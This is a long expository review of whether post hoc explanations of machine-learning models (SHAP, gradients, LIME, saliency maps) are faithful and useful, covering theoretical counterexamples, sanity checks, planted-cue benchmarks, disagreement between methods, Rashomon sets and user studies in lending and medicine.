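At the input (1, 1), the fact that $x_1 = 1$ is enough to guarantee an output of 1, whatever the value of $x_2$. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0. It is 1 if we know only that $x_1 = 1$, and 2 if we know only that $x_2 = 1$. The Shapley values are therefore

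$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 2) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(2 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 1.$$

The feature $x_1$ gets no credit, even though it guarantees the output, and the other feature gets all of it. Opposite effects have cancelled again, because learning $x_1$ first raises the expected output by 1 and learning it second lowers the expected output by 1. Changing $x_1$ to 0 raises the output from 1 to 3, so it would be wrong to conclude from the zero that $x_1$ doesn't matter.

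Scores can also change because of cases that have little to do with the person in question. In *Explainability is Not a Game*, Huang and Marques-Silva imagine a college that predicts how many extracurricular activities its students do. For honours students, the prediction is always 1. In one version of the model, SHAP gives honours status a score of zero for a particular honours student. If only the predictions for arts students outside the honours programme are changed, SHAP ranks honours status as the most important feature for that same student.

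To see how common such problems are, Huang and Marques-Silva checked every non-constant function of four yes/no features with a yes/no output. They call a feature *irrelevant* to a prediction if it doesn't appear in any minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. In more than 55% of the functions, an irrelevant feature could outscore a relevant one. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature could have the highest score. These are percentages of functions, so they don't measure how many individual predictions are affected. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), also by Huang and Marques-Silva, proves that functions with misleading rankings exist for any number of yes/no features, which would include the loan model's 30.

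A defender of SHAP can reply that this definition of relevance isn't the only reasonable one. In the four-row example, $x_2$ makes no difference when $x_1 = 1$ but a large difference otherwise. Shapley values divide the gap between the prediction and the average prediction, and $x_2$ helps determine that average. This is a good defence of the calculation, but an anchor would be more useful to a reader who wants to know which facts about an applicant were enough for a rejection.

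*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies whether an outside auditor can detect misleading explanations. The auditor can't run the model but can collect the decisions and explanations that random people received. Each explanation consists of a simple rule and a region in which the rule is supposed to match the model. The auditor looks for other people in that region and checks whether the rule predicts their decisions.

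The number of cases the auditor needs is roughly inversely proportional to the share of people in a region. If each explanation covers one applicant in a million, the auditor needs on the order of a million applicants. Regions can be much smaller when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example with data on three nested spheres, where any linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or has a region that contains at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of features. For 30 features, that is about one case in 69 trillion.

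The analysis doesn't cover SHAP, since a SHAP explanation doesn't come with a region. It also wouldn't apply to an auditor who can run the model on invented inputs, because they could create as many cases inside the region as they like.

### How much this matters for trained networks

The worst cases in these theorems may be rare. Training doesn't necessarily tend to produce the functions in Bilodeau and colleagues' proof, even though a network could compute them. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that gradients did better on tabular data than on images because networks trained on tabular data can be quite simple.

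The existing evidence is too weak to settle how often explanations fail in practice. Researchers chose the distributions of the quadratic and four-feature functions for mathematical convenience. The experiments used trained networks, but the networks were small and the tests made poor use of the scores. Defenders who say that failures are rare in practice also need evidence, and the existing experiments don't favour their view.

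A second reply is to limit the model's complexity, or report a limit it already satisfies. Suppose a lender approves every applicant with a score above 0, and tells a rejected applicant that €5,000 more income would have given them a score of 0.2. This describes the model at only one point. If the lender can also guarantee that the score changes by at most 0.1 per €1,000 of income, then any raise between €3,000 and €7,000 would have been enough, as long as nothing else changed. Günther and colleagues prove a general version of this for functions with a limited rate of change.

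The safe range depends on how tight a limit the lender can guarantee. If the lender could only guarantee a change of at most 10 per €1,000, the safe range would be just €20 on either side. The recipient also has to know the limit, because otherwise they can't use it to rule out models.

Even if this reply is correct, Rudin seems partly right, since explanations are informative only when the model is simple enough. But a model can be that simple and still be unreadable. A tree of depth 20 can have more than a million leaves, and a function can change slowly while depending on thousands of features in complicated ways. Some useful models may therefore be too complex to read but regular enough for explanations to be informative about nearby inputs.

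However, limiting a model's complexity doesn't make every explanation of it easy to interpret. Létoffé and colleagues construct continuous models with a limited rate of change in which SHAP still gives all the credit to an irrelevant feature and a score of zero to the one that matters. A robustness guarantee can let an explanation rule out some model behaviors even when the usual interpretation of that explanation is wrong.

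The best reply is to ask a specific question and run the model to answer it. If the lender's model uses 30 yes/no features, 30 runs show the exact effect of changing each feature for one applicant, and another 435 show the effect of changing each pair, however complex the model is. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a similar method for continuous features, which makes random changes and checks whether the output moves. They calculate that if the model's maximum rate of change is known and fairly low, about 20,000 runs would detect, with over 90% probability, whether changes of up to 5% in ten features can move the output by more than 1%.

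The number of direct queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. Querying also requires access to the model, which a rejected applicant usually doesn't have, and a clear question, which someone exploring an unfamiliar model may not have yet. But a company or regulator with both has little reason to infer an answer from SHAP scores when it could measure it. KernelSHAP also has to run the model many times to compute its scores.

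To settle the matter for trained networks, researchers could measure how much an explanation improves predictions of what the model will do:

1. Choose the question and the size of the changes before computing any explanations.
2. Train many networks in the usual way, take inputs from the population that the networks are meant for, and run the networks on changed inputs to get the true answers.
3. Train one predictor to guess these answers from the input, the network's output and the explanation, and another to guess them without the explanation.
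4. Give a third predictor the results of direct queries instead, using as many runs of the network as the explanation needed.
5. Compare all three on networks that none of them has seen.

If the first predictor did no better than the second, this would be strong evidence that the explanation adds nothing useful for that question. If the first predictor did better than both others, the worst-case theorems would matter little for networks of that kind. Trained predictors would avoid the problem with signs in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, because they could learn to divide a score by the distance from the baseline. The answer could well differ between a small network for credit data and a large one for images, and between a question about one feature and one about many.

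## Whether explanations match the model in experiments

Madsen and colleagues describe the reliability of post hoc methods as "difficult to establish". The main obstacle is that researchers seldom know which features a model uses, so they have no correct answer to compare an explanation with.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) imagine a network that detects cancer in X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre. The cancer centre has many more cancer cases and stamps the time in a corner of its images, so the network could predict cancer from the timestamp alone. Someone who suspects this can remove the timestamps and see whether the predictions change. But nobody can list every such artefact in advance, and people want explanations mainly to find the ones they haven't thought of.

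Asking doctors whether an explanation looks right doesn't show whether it matches the model, because a heat map that highlights the tumour will seem sensible to them even if the network used the timestamp. Researchers have therefore developed several indirect tests.

### Removing the top-ranked features

One common test removes features in order of their attribution scores and records how quickly the prediction changes. Sarpong and Commey also describe the reverse test, which starts from something like a blurred image and adds the top-ranked features first. If the scores are faithful, the prediction should rise quickly.

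Interactions between features can make this test give wrong results. Suppose a model approves anyone who has a guarantor or owns a home, and an applicant has both. Removing the guarantor doesn't change the decision, because owning a home is enough. Zhou and colleagues point out that the test would then rate whichever feature was removed first as useless.

The altered inputs may also be unlike anything in the training data. Some researchers deal with this by removing the top-ranked features from the whole dataset and training a new model. If accuracy falls, they conclude that the features were important. But if the original model used only income, and a new model can predict equally well from postcode, accuracy won't fall and the test will wrongly reject a correct explanation.

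The result also depends on how the test removes a feature, as Han and colleagues' experiment on life expectancy showed.

### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested something more basic, namely whether a heat map depends on what the network has learned at all. Their main test works as follows:

1. Compute the heat map for a trained network.
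2. Replace the weights in the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Continue layer by layer until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original, for example by the correlation between their rankings of the pixels.

A second test trains one network on correct labels and another on shuffled labels. The second network can memorise its labels, but it can't learn any real relationship between images and labels. If the maps for both networks are the same, they don't explain such a relationship.

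Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which makes a coarse heat map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network Adebayo and colleagues scrambled, and they looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no trained model.

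Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. Its explanation for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's outline after the researchers had scrambled many of the model's layers. The ranking of the pixels also stayed similar if they ignored the signs of the scores. When they included the signs, the rank correlation with the original explanation fell to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers.

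With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients roughly multiplies each pixel's value by a gradient. Suppose three pixels have the values 10, 5 and 0.

| | Gradients | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.3, −0.2, 0.4 | 3, −1, 0 |
| Scrambled network | −0.2, 0.3, −0.5 | −2, 1.5, 0 |

The scrambling has reversed the sign of every nonzero score. But in a heat map of absolute values, the brightest pixel still stands out most and the black one stays blank. Someone who judges the maps by eye could easily mistake the scrambled network's map for an explanation of a trained network.

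### What the scrambling test can miss

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that a worthless explanation can do very well on this test. A method that outputs new random numbers every time produces unrelated maps before and after scrambling, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients of deep networks are noisy, and this may explain part of their success on the test.

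Binder and colleagues also ran a removal test on 1,000 photographs, replacing the 30 highest-scoring regions of each with blurred patches. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which had done badly on the scrambling test, clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients.

Part of their explanation is that scrambling the top layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the top layers can't either, so a correct map should leave the lake blank both before and after the scrambling. Some networks also have *skip connections*, which carry a copy of a layer's input around that layer. Scrambling one layer of such a network left its scores for 1,000 classes strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful explanation shouldn't have changed much.

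Even when a network's upper layers have random weights, the strongest signals from the lower layers tend to dominate. For example, a neuron might have two groups of inputs, equal in number, with values in one group ten times as large as in the other. A result proved by Binder and colleagues implies that if all the weights are random and the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it only about 3% of the time.

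These arguments are convincing for partly randomized networks, but they are a weaker defence of guided backpropagation, whose maps didn't change even when every layer was random.

Results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed this version of the test, so the paper concludes that the test gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

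The choice of similarity measure can also decide the outcome. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one heat map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after the researchers scrambled the whole network, but its top 10% of patches overlapped with the original top 10% only about as much as expected by chance. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses the scrambling test but leaves out one of the test's original similarity measures because of Binder and colleagues' criticism.

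The test is still used, and its results are easy to misread. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied it to a network that detects crop diseases, using 40 images of apple plants. After the top layer and the block below it were scrambled, SmoothGrad's maps still had a correlation of 0.81 with the originals, compared with 0.37 for GradCAM. The paper concludes that much of SmoothGrad's map reflects low-level image structure, regardless of what the classifier has learned. However, SmoothGrad's correlation fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 once earlier blocks were scrambled too. An edge detector's map wouldn't have changed at all, so the SmoothGrad maps probably depended on features that the lower layers had learned.

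Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether scrambling has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. Sarpong and Commey likewise consider passing it necessary but not sufficient. A method has to respond to the model in order to explain it, but its explanation can still be wrong.

### Planting a cue

To test whether an explanation is right, researchers can train a model so that they know what it uses. Adding a cue that is perfectly correlated with the label doesn't guarantee this, because the model may ignore the cue. Zhou and colleagues examined an earlier dataset in which the background always revealed whether a photograph showed a dog or a bird. The benchmark was based on the assumption that a correct explanation should highlight only the background. But a network trained on this dataset was also accurate when it saw only the animal, so nobody could tell which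 of the two it used. Zhou and colleagues make a similar objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019).

Their own method makes everything except the cue useless:

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species and keep each label with probability $r$, otherwise switching it to the other species. If $r = 0.5$, the bird no longer gives any information about the label.
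2. Add a cue, such as a watermark, to every image in one of the new classes.
3. Train a network. Without the cue, its expected accuracy can't exceed the larger of $r$ and $1 - r$, which is 50% in this case.
4. If the network is much more accurate than that, it must be using the cue. Measure the share of the attribution that falls on the region $C$ where the cue can appear:

$$\text{Attr}(C) = \frac{\sum_{i \in C} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} |s_i|},$$

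where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with five kinds of cue (watermarks, blurring, noise, and changes in brightness or hue). For the roughly 70 networks that were more than 95% accurate, nearly all of the attribution should have fallen on the region $C$. None of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, giving $C$ 69% of the attribution on average, but $C$ covered 40% of the image on average, so even a uniform spread would have given it 40%. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, GradCAM and LIME did worse than SHAP.

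The methods often found a watermark when an image had one, but they failed to show when the network was relying on the absence of a watermark. A network can legitimately assign an image to the second class because it has no watermark, and a heat map has trouble showing that something is missing. None of the methods reliably found subtle cues either, which are the ones people are most likely to overlook.

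For text, Zhou and colleagues took beer reviews, assigned the labels at random, and changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in one class and to "a" in the other. The networks were over 97% accurate, so they must have relied on these words. A network's *attention weights* determine how much each word contributes to its representation of the text, and people often read them as an explanation. In the first experiment, the articles got 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

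Zhou and colleagues also tested models designed to be more interpretable, which first select a few words and then classify the review from those words alone. These models nearly always selected articles. But when the researchers made the articles informative in only one half of each review, the models sometimes selected irrelevant articles from the other half. A person reading the selection would wrongly think those words mattered too.

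The standard of nearly 100% may be too strict for images. Suppose a network's score is

$$10c + 0.02(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{500}),$$

where the cue $c$ and each of the 500 other pixels are independently −1 or +1, and the network's decision depends on whether the score is positive. The pixels mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by less than 0.5, so the cue practically always decides the outcome. But relative to a baseline of zero, the cue contributes 10 in absolute terms and the pixels contribute $500 \times 0.02 = 10$ between them. A correct attribution would therefore give the cue only half of the total. It would still rank the cue far above every other pixel, so it would be fairer to test the ranking as well as the share. This objection doesn't explain why results varied so much between cues, and it can't rescue attention weights that barely distinguish the important words from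 the rest.

Some newer tests with planted effects have stricter criteria for success. *AllotNet* (2026) describes an interpretable model of how people think humanitarian aid should be allocated, which its developers tested on a synthetic population with known preferences. They set the pass marks before training. For example, the model's ranking of seven criteria had to correlate at least 0.85 with the planted ranking and have the same top three. They also kept secret any threshold that would reveal the size of a planted effect. The paper warns that passing all eight coded checks wouldn't confirm every conclusion in the specification.

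*AGOP-IxG* (2026) provides a controlled benchmark for attributions on tabular data, including those from Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME. It converts all scores to positive shares that add up to 1. This makes the methods easier to compare, but the benchmark then can't detect when an explanation gets the direction of an effect wrong.

### Comparing methods with each other

Most practitioners have no planted cue to check against, so they compare several explanations of the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign, but nearly all thought the raw scores of different methods weren't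 comparable.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained to predict COMPAS scores from seven features, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. For news articles, they counted how often two methods put the same word in the same position among their top 11 words. Most pairs agreed on fewer than 10% of positions. This measure is strict, since random rankings of the around 44 words in each text would agree on about 2% of positions.

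For photographs, agreement between explanation methods depended on whether they scored patches of the image or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored large patches. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with *gradient × input*, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. The two pairs agreed much less with each other. We would expect this even for a linear model such as $3x_1 + x_2$. At the input (0.1, 2), the gradients are 3 and 1, so $x_1$ ranks first. The contributions relative to zero are 0.3 and 2, so $x_2$ ranks first. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures how much the output changes per unit change in a feature,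 while the contribution measures how much the feature's value adds to the output.

Methods can also disagree because one explains a probability and another explains log-odds. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore requires all methods in a comparison to explain the same output. Otherwise, their disagreement is weak evidence about which method is better.

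Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove much either, because methods with similar formulas can make the same mistake. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both performed close to guessing in most of Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments.

To see how people choose between conflicting explanations, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 data scientists and researchers five pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. They had picked pairs that disagreed strongly, so the study doesn't measure how common disagreement is. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements and gradient × input in 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, another third were that an explanation matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

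Intuition is a risky guide here, since a doctor's intuition would favour a heat map of the tumour over one that exposed the timestamp.

Krishna and colleagues also report that, of the 14 respondents who said they had encountered disagreements in their own work, 86% had no principled way of resolving them. Seven used personal rules of thumb and five had no clear approach. The other two suggested measuring faithfulness, which is the most sensible of these answers but leaves open how to measure it. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* observes that there are so many measures that users still don't know how to proceed.

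### Retraining the model

Explanations can also change because the model does. If someone trains a model again with a different random seed, they may get another member of the Rashomon set, about as accurate as the first but reliant on different features. Formally, for a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, the set contains every model whose average error $L$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best model's:

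$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon\}.$$

Suppose that an outcome is exactly $x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is savings. Both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Consider two linear models:

- Model A: $1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$
- Model B: $0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2$

Model A's error is $0.5(x_1 - x_2)$, which is usually small because income and savings are similar. Its mean squared error is 0.05, while the outcome has a variance of 3.8, so the model accounts for 98.7% of the variation. Model B has the same mean squared error, so both models are in the Rashomon set for $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Yet A relies three times as much on income as on savings, and B does the reverse. If the two features were uncorrelated, each model would account for only 75% of the variation.

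Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this creates a conflict between three things people want from a ranking of features:

- *Faithful*: if a model relies more on one feature than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every model.
- *Complete*: the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of attribution scores.)

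The proof is that a complete ranking must put either income or savings first, and a stable ranking must put the same one first for both models. If it puts income first, it is unfaithful to model B, and if it puts savings first, it is unfaithful to model A.

Caraker and colleagues checked this proof by computer. It requires only two models that rank a pair of correlated features in opposite orders, regardless of how the models work or how the scores are computed. But the result nearly restates that condition, because no single ranking can match two models that disagree. Its practical importance depends on how often retraining produces such models.

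If two features play identical roles in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, each should rank above the other half the time, which is why Caraker and colleagues compare the ranking to a coin flip. Real features are rarely so similar, and one may rank higher nearly every time. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%, and they think the true share is probably higher because the survey had limited statistical power. This is good evidence that the problem is common, but it doesn't show how much of a typical ranking changes.

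They also estimate how large the problem is for particular types of model, and these estimates need much stronger assumptions. For boosted trees, they assume that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the trees split on it, and that whichever correlated feature the first tree uses absorbs most of the shared signal. If the correlation is $\rho$, the first feature should then seem $1/(1 - \rho^2)$ times as important as the others in its group. Their own simulations often gave quite different ratios of split counts:

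| | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.10 | 5.26 |
| Trees of depth 1 | 1.28 | 1.99 |
| Trees of depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Trees of depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.49 |

Caraker and colleagues describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction and improve the fit for the shallowest trees with a correction factor.

They say that the lasso keeps exactly one of a group of correlated features, which would make the ratio infinite. This seems wrong as a general statement. If we fit a lasso to the income and savings example with unlimited data, it gives both features the same weight unless the penalty is large enough to remove both. This doesn't affect the core proof.

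### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues' remedy is to give up completeness. They train 25 or more models with different seeds and average each feature's mean absolute SHAP value across the models. They report that the order of a pair of features then flips less than 1% of the time, and that features with identical roles come out as ties.

The number of models needed depends on the pair of features. Suppose the difference between two features' scores is normally distributed across models, with a mean half its standard deviation. An average over 25 models then ranks the two features in the wrong order about 0.6% of the time. If the mean is only a fifth of the standard deviation, the error rate is 16%, and reducing it to 5% would take 68 models.

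An average can also misdescribe the model someone actually uses. Averaging the scores of models A and B gives a tie between income and savings. This correctly describes their roles in the outcome, but a bank that uses model A still relies three times as much on income as on savings. The average therefore suits a researcher studying the outcome, but not an applicant the bank has rejected. The bank could avoid the conflict by making its decisions with the average of the two models, which here is $x_1 + x_2$ and is more accurate than either.

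Interpretable models have Rashomon sets too. Anyone can read the weights of models A and B, which describe each model perfectly, but a reader can't tell from one model's weights that another model would have been just as good. Explainable boosting machines reduce the problem by dividing effects more evenly among correlated features. For any type of model, one can also report the range of a feature's importance across the Rashomon set instead of a single score, as Fisher and colleagues do.

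### What a convincing test would include

A model's supplier can manipulate its explanations, so someone other than the supplier should design the test and run it. It should

- state which question the explanation answers, and make every method explain the same output,
- use models whose important features are known because the training data made all other features useless, and confirm this by changing the features and running the model,
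- include subtle cues, cues that work by being absent, interactions, and irrelevant features that resemble the important ones,
- score the sign and ranking of the features as well as the share of attribution they get,
- compare each method with random scores and, for images, with an edge detector,
- repeat everything with several random seeds,
- fix the pass marks before training.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before analysing a real model. Developers train similar models that are guaranteed to use known features, then check whether their explanation method finds those features. For the X-ray network, they could plant watermarks of different sizes and see which ones the method detects. Failure would be a good reason not to rely on the method for that network, but success would be weaker evidence in its favour, because a natural artefact may be spread across the whole image or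 depend on several features at once.

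## Whether explanations help the people who use them

An explanation can match the model perfectly and still not help anyone, because readers may misunderstand it, ignore it or already know what it tells them. People use explanations to predict what a model will do, to catch its mistakes, to make better decisions with its advice, and to challenge decisions about themselves. If an explanation helps with one of these tasks, that is only weak evidence that it will help with another.

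### Predicting what a model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students took two kinds of test:

- **New inputs.** They studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for other inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the test.
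- **Edited inputs.** They saw an input, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output for the edited version. They did this without explanations and then with them.

The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so students couldn't do well just by giving the true answer.

On the income data, LIME raised the students' accuracy by 11 percentage points from an average of about 71% (95% confidence interval 2 to 20). On the film reviews it raised accuracy by only 1 point, which could easily be chance. Explanations from a prototype network improved predictions for edited inputs by 9.5 points (1 to 18), but that network is interpretable by design, so this result isn't evidence for post hoc methods. None of the other explanations, including anchors and a combination of several methods, had a clear effect.

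These were the only two significant results in 20 comparisons, and we would expect about one by chance. No group repeated the test without explanations, so practice may also have contributed, though probably not much, since most of the other changes were small.

An anchor doesn't show what the model will predict when the anchor no longer applies. In one example, the anchor for a positive review was the single word "bittersweet". The edited review replaced that word with "teary", and the students could not tell from the anchor that the prediction had become negative.

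Hase and Bansal also asked the students to rate the explanations from 1 to 7. They found no evidence that students who gave higher ratings were better at predicting the model's outputs. User ratings are therefore a poor way to tell whether an explanation helps.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found that transparency can help people predict a model's output if the model is small. In the paper's first experiment, 1,250 people estimated New York apartment prices. A control group had no model. The rest had help from a linear model with either two or eight features, and saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were much better at predicting their model's output than the other groups with a model. The reported test statistic implies a difference of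 about 0.9 standard deviations.

### Catching mistakes

People who saw the model's coefficients were no better than others at noticing when it was wrong. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. They stayed closer to this inflated price than people who didn't see the coefficients. The difference was only about 0.2 standard deviations, but about 0.3 when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices.

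The likely reason is that the coefficients distracted people from the odd layout. In a later experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when a note pointed out which apartments were unusual. People also corrected the transparent model's mistakes better when they had made their own estimates before seeing it.

This should concern advocates of interpretable models, because the participants could see the model's actual computation. However, they were laypeople making quick estimates, whereas the doctors and researchers who found the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data were experts looking for faults in the model as a whole.

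Post hoc explanations can also reveal faults in a whole model. In the husky-and-wolf experiment, they led most students to notice that a classifier relied on snow. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether this still works when people don't know what to look for. They trained some dog-breed classifiers to rely on a planted cue, and asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. They warned one of the two groups of participants about possible planted cues.

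Participants saw either predictions alone or predictions with one of three explanations. These were SmoothGrad heat maps, the training images that had influenced the prediction most, and TCAV, which measures how strongly a model responds to concepts that someone has specified. The median ratings were:

| | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
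|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning, and that only TCAV was effective with one. This seems slightly too harsh. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the flawed models a point lower than the sound ones, while people who saw only predictions rated both the same. But their median rating of the flawed models was 3, the middle of the scale, so these explanations raised some doubt without leading people to reject the model. The influential images lowered the ratings of sound models as much as those of flawed ones, which suggests that they made people suspicious of models in general.

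*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure that works for every type of explanation, and the paper gives more reason to hope that unknown cues can be detected. But even if an explanation contains a detectable sign of a flaw, a person still has to notice and understand that sign.

A large medical experiment shows how hard this can be. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. Each clinician was meant to see two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

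| | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73% without AI. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it, even though the map highlighted areas outside the lungs.

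With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the heat maps were useless. But even an improvement of 7.2 points would not have made up for the 11.3 points lost to the biased predictions, so the heat maps were clearly not an adequate safeguard here.

### Making better decisions

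Some studies credit explanations with improvements that come from the model's predictions. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, separates the two in a meta-analysis of 33 studies in which people made yes/no decisions:

- Compared with no help at all, predictions with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations.
- Compared with predictions alone, they improved it by 0.09, with a confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.16.

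If performance is normally distributed, an improvement of 0.09 means that a typical person with explanations does better than about 54% of people with only the predictions. Even this may be too optimistic, because the effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05, which wasn't statistically significant, in those with a low risk. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples.

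This is the best estimate of the average effect, and its main contribution is to show that the disappointing results of individual trials weren't just due to chance. But even when the average effect is near zero, explanations can help in some situations and do harm in others.

Medical studies have had mixed results. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans without AI, then with AI predictions, then with SmoothGrad maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions, but the further rise to 88.5% with the maps wasn't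 significant.

Positive results are hard to interpret without knowing how often the model was wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but all the advice in the study was correct, so anything that made people follow it more often would have improved their accuracy.

This can happen even if the model makes mistakes. Suppose a model is right about 80% of yes/no cases, and people follow it 70% of the time whether it is right or wrong. Their accuracy is

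$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 62\%.$$

If an explanation persuades them to follow the model 80% of the time, their accuracy rises to

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%.$$

The explanation has improved users' decisions overall, but they now catch only 20% of the model's mistakes instead of 30%. A study should therefore report results separately for the model's correct and incorrect predictions.

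Fluent written explanations could make this problem worse. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025) describes an experiment in which 156 community screeners judged 48 entries to a global health competition. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from GPT-4, and some also saw its reasons. iStart's trade-press article *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports the researchers' conclusion that such explanations don't necessarily improve decisions. It also warns that they can increase trust without increasing accuracy. Digital Health Insights (2026) describes a similar concern from a recent *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care doctors and laypeople diagnosed skin lesions.

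*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations help when they let people check whether an answer is correct, but that explanations rarely do this. For example, if a program draws its route through a maze, anyone can check that the route works. But a list of the features behind a loan decision doesn't let a loan officer check whether the applicant will repay.

An explanation also has to add something people don't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments. In the first experiment, all three explanations tested helped people detect deceptive texts. In the second, where people judged whether texts were positive or negative, the explanations contained hardly any useful information that people didn't already have. Before a trial, researchers could find out whether explanations are likely to add anything by testing a few people without them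 and checking what they get wrong.

Another possibility is that people need to learn when to rely on a model. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI to either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. When participants got explanations but were never given the correct answers, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When they got both, it did 0.30 standard deviations better, though this estimate is uncertain enough that its interval includes zero.

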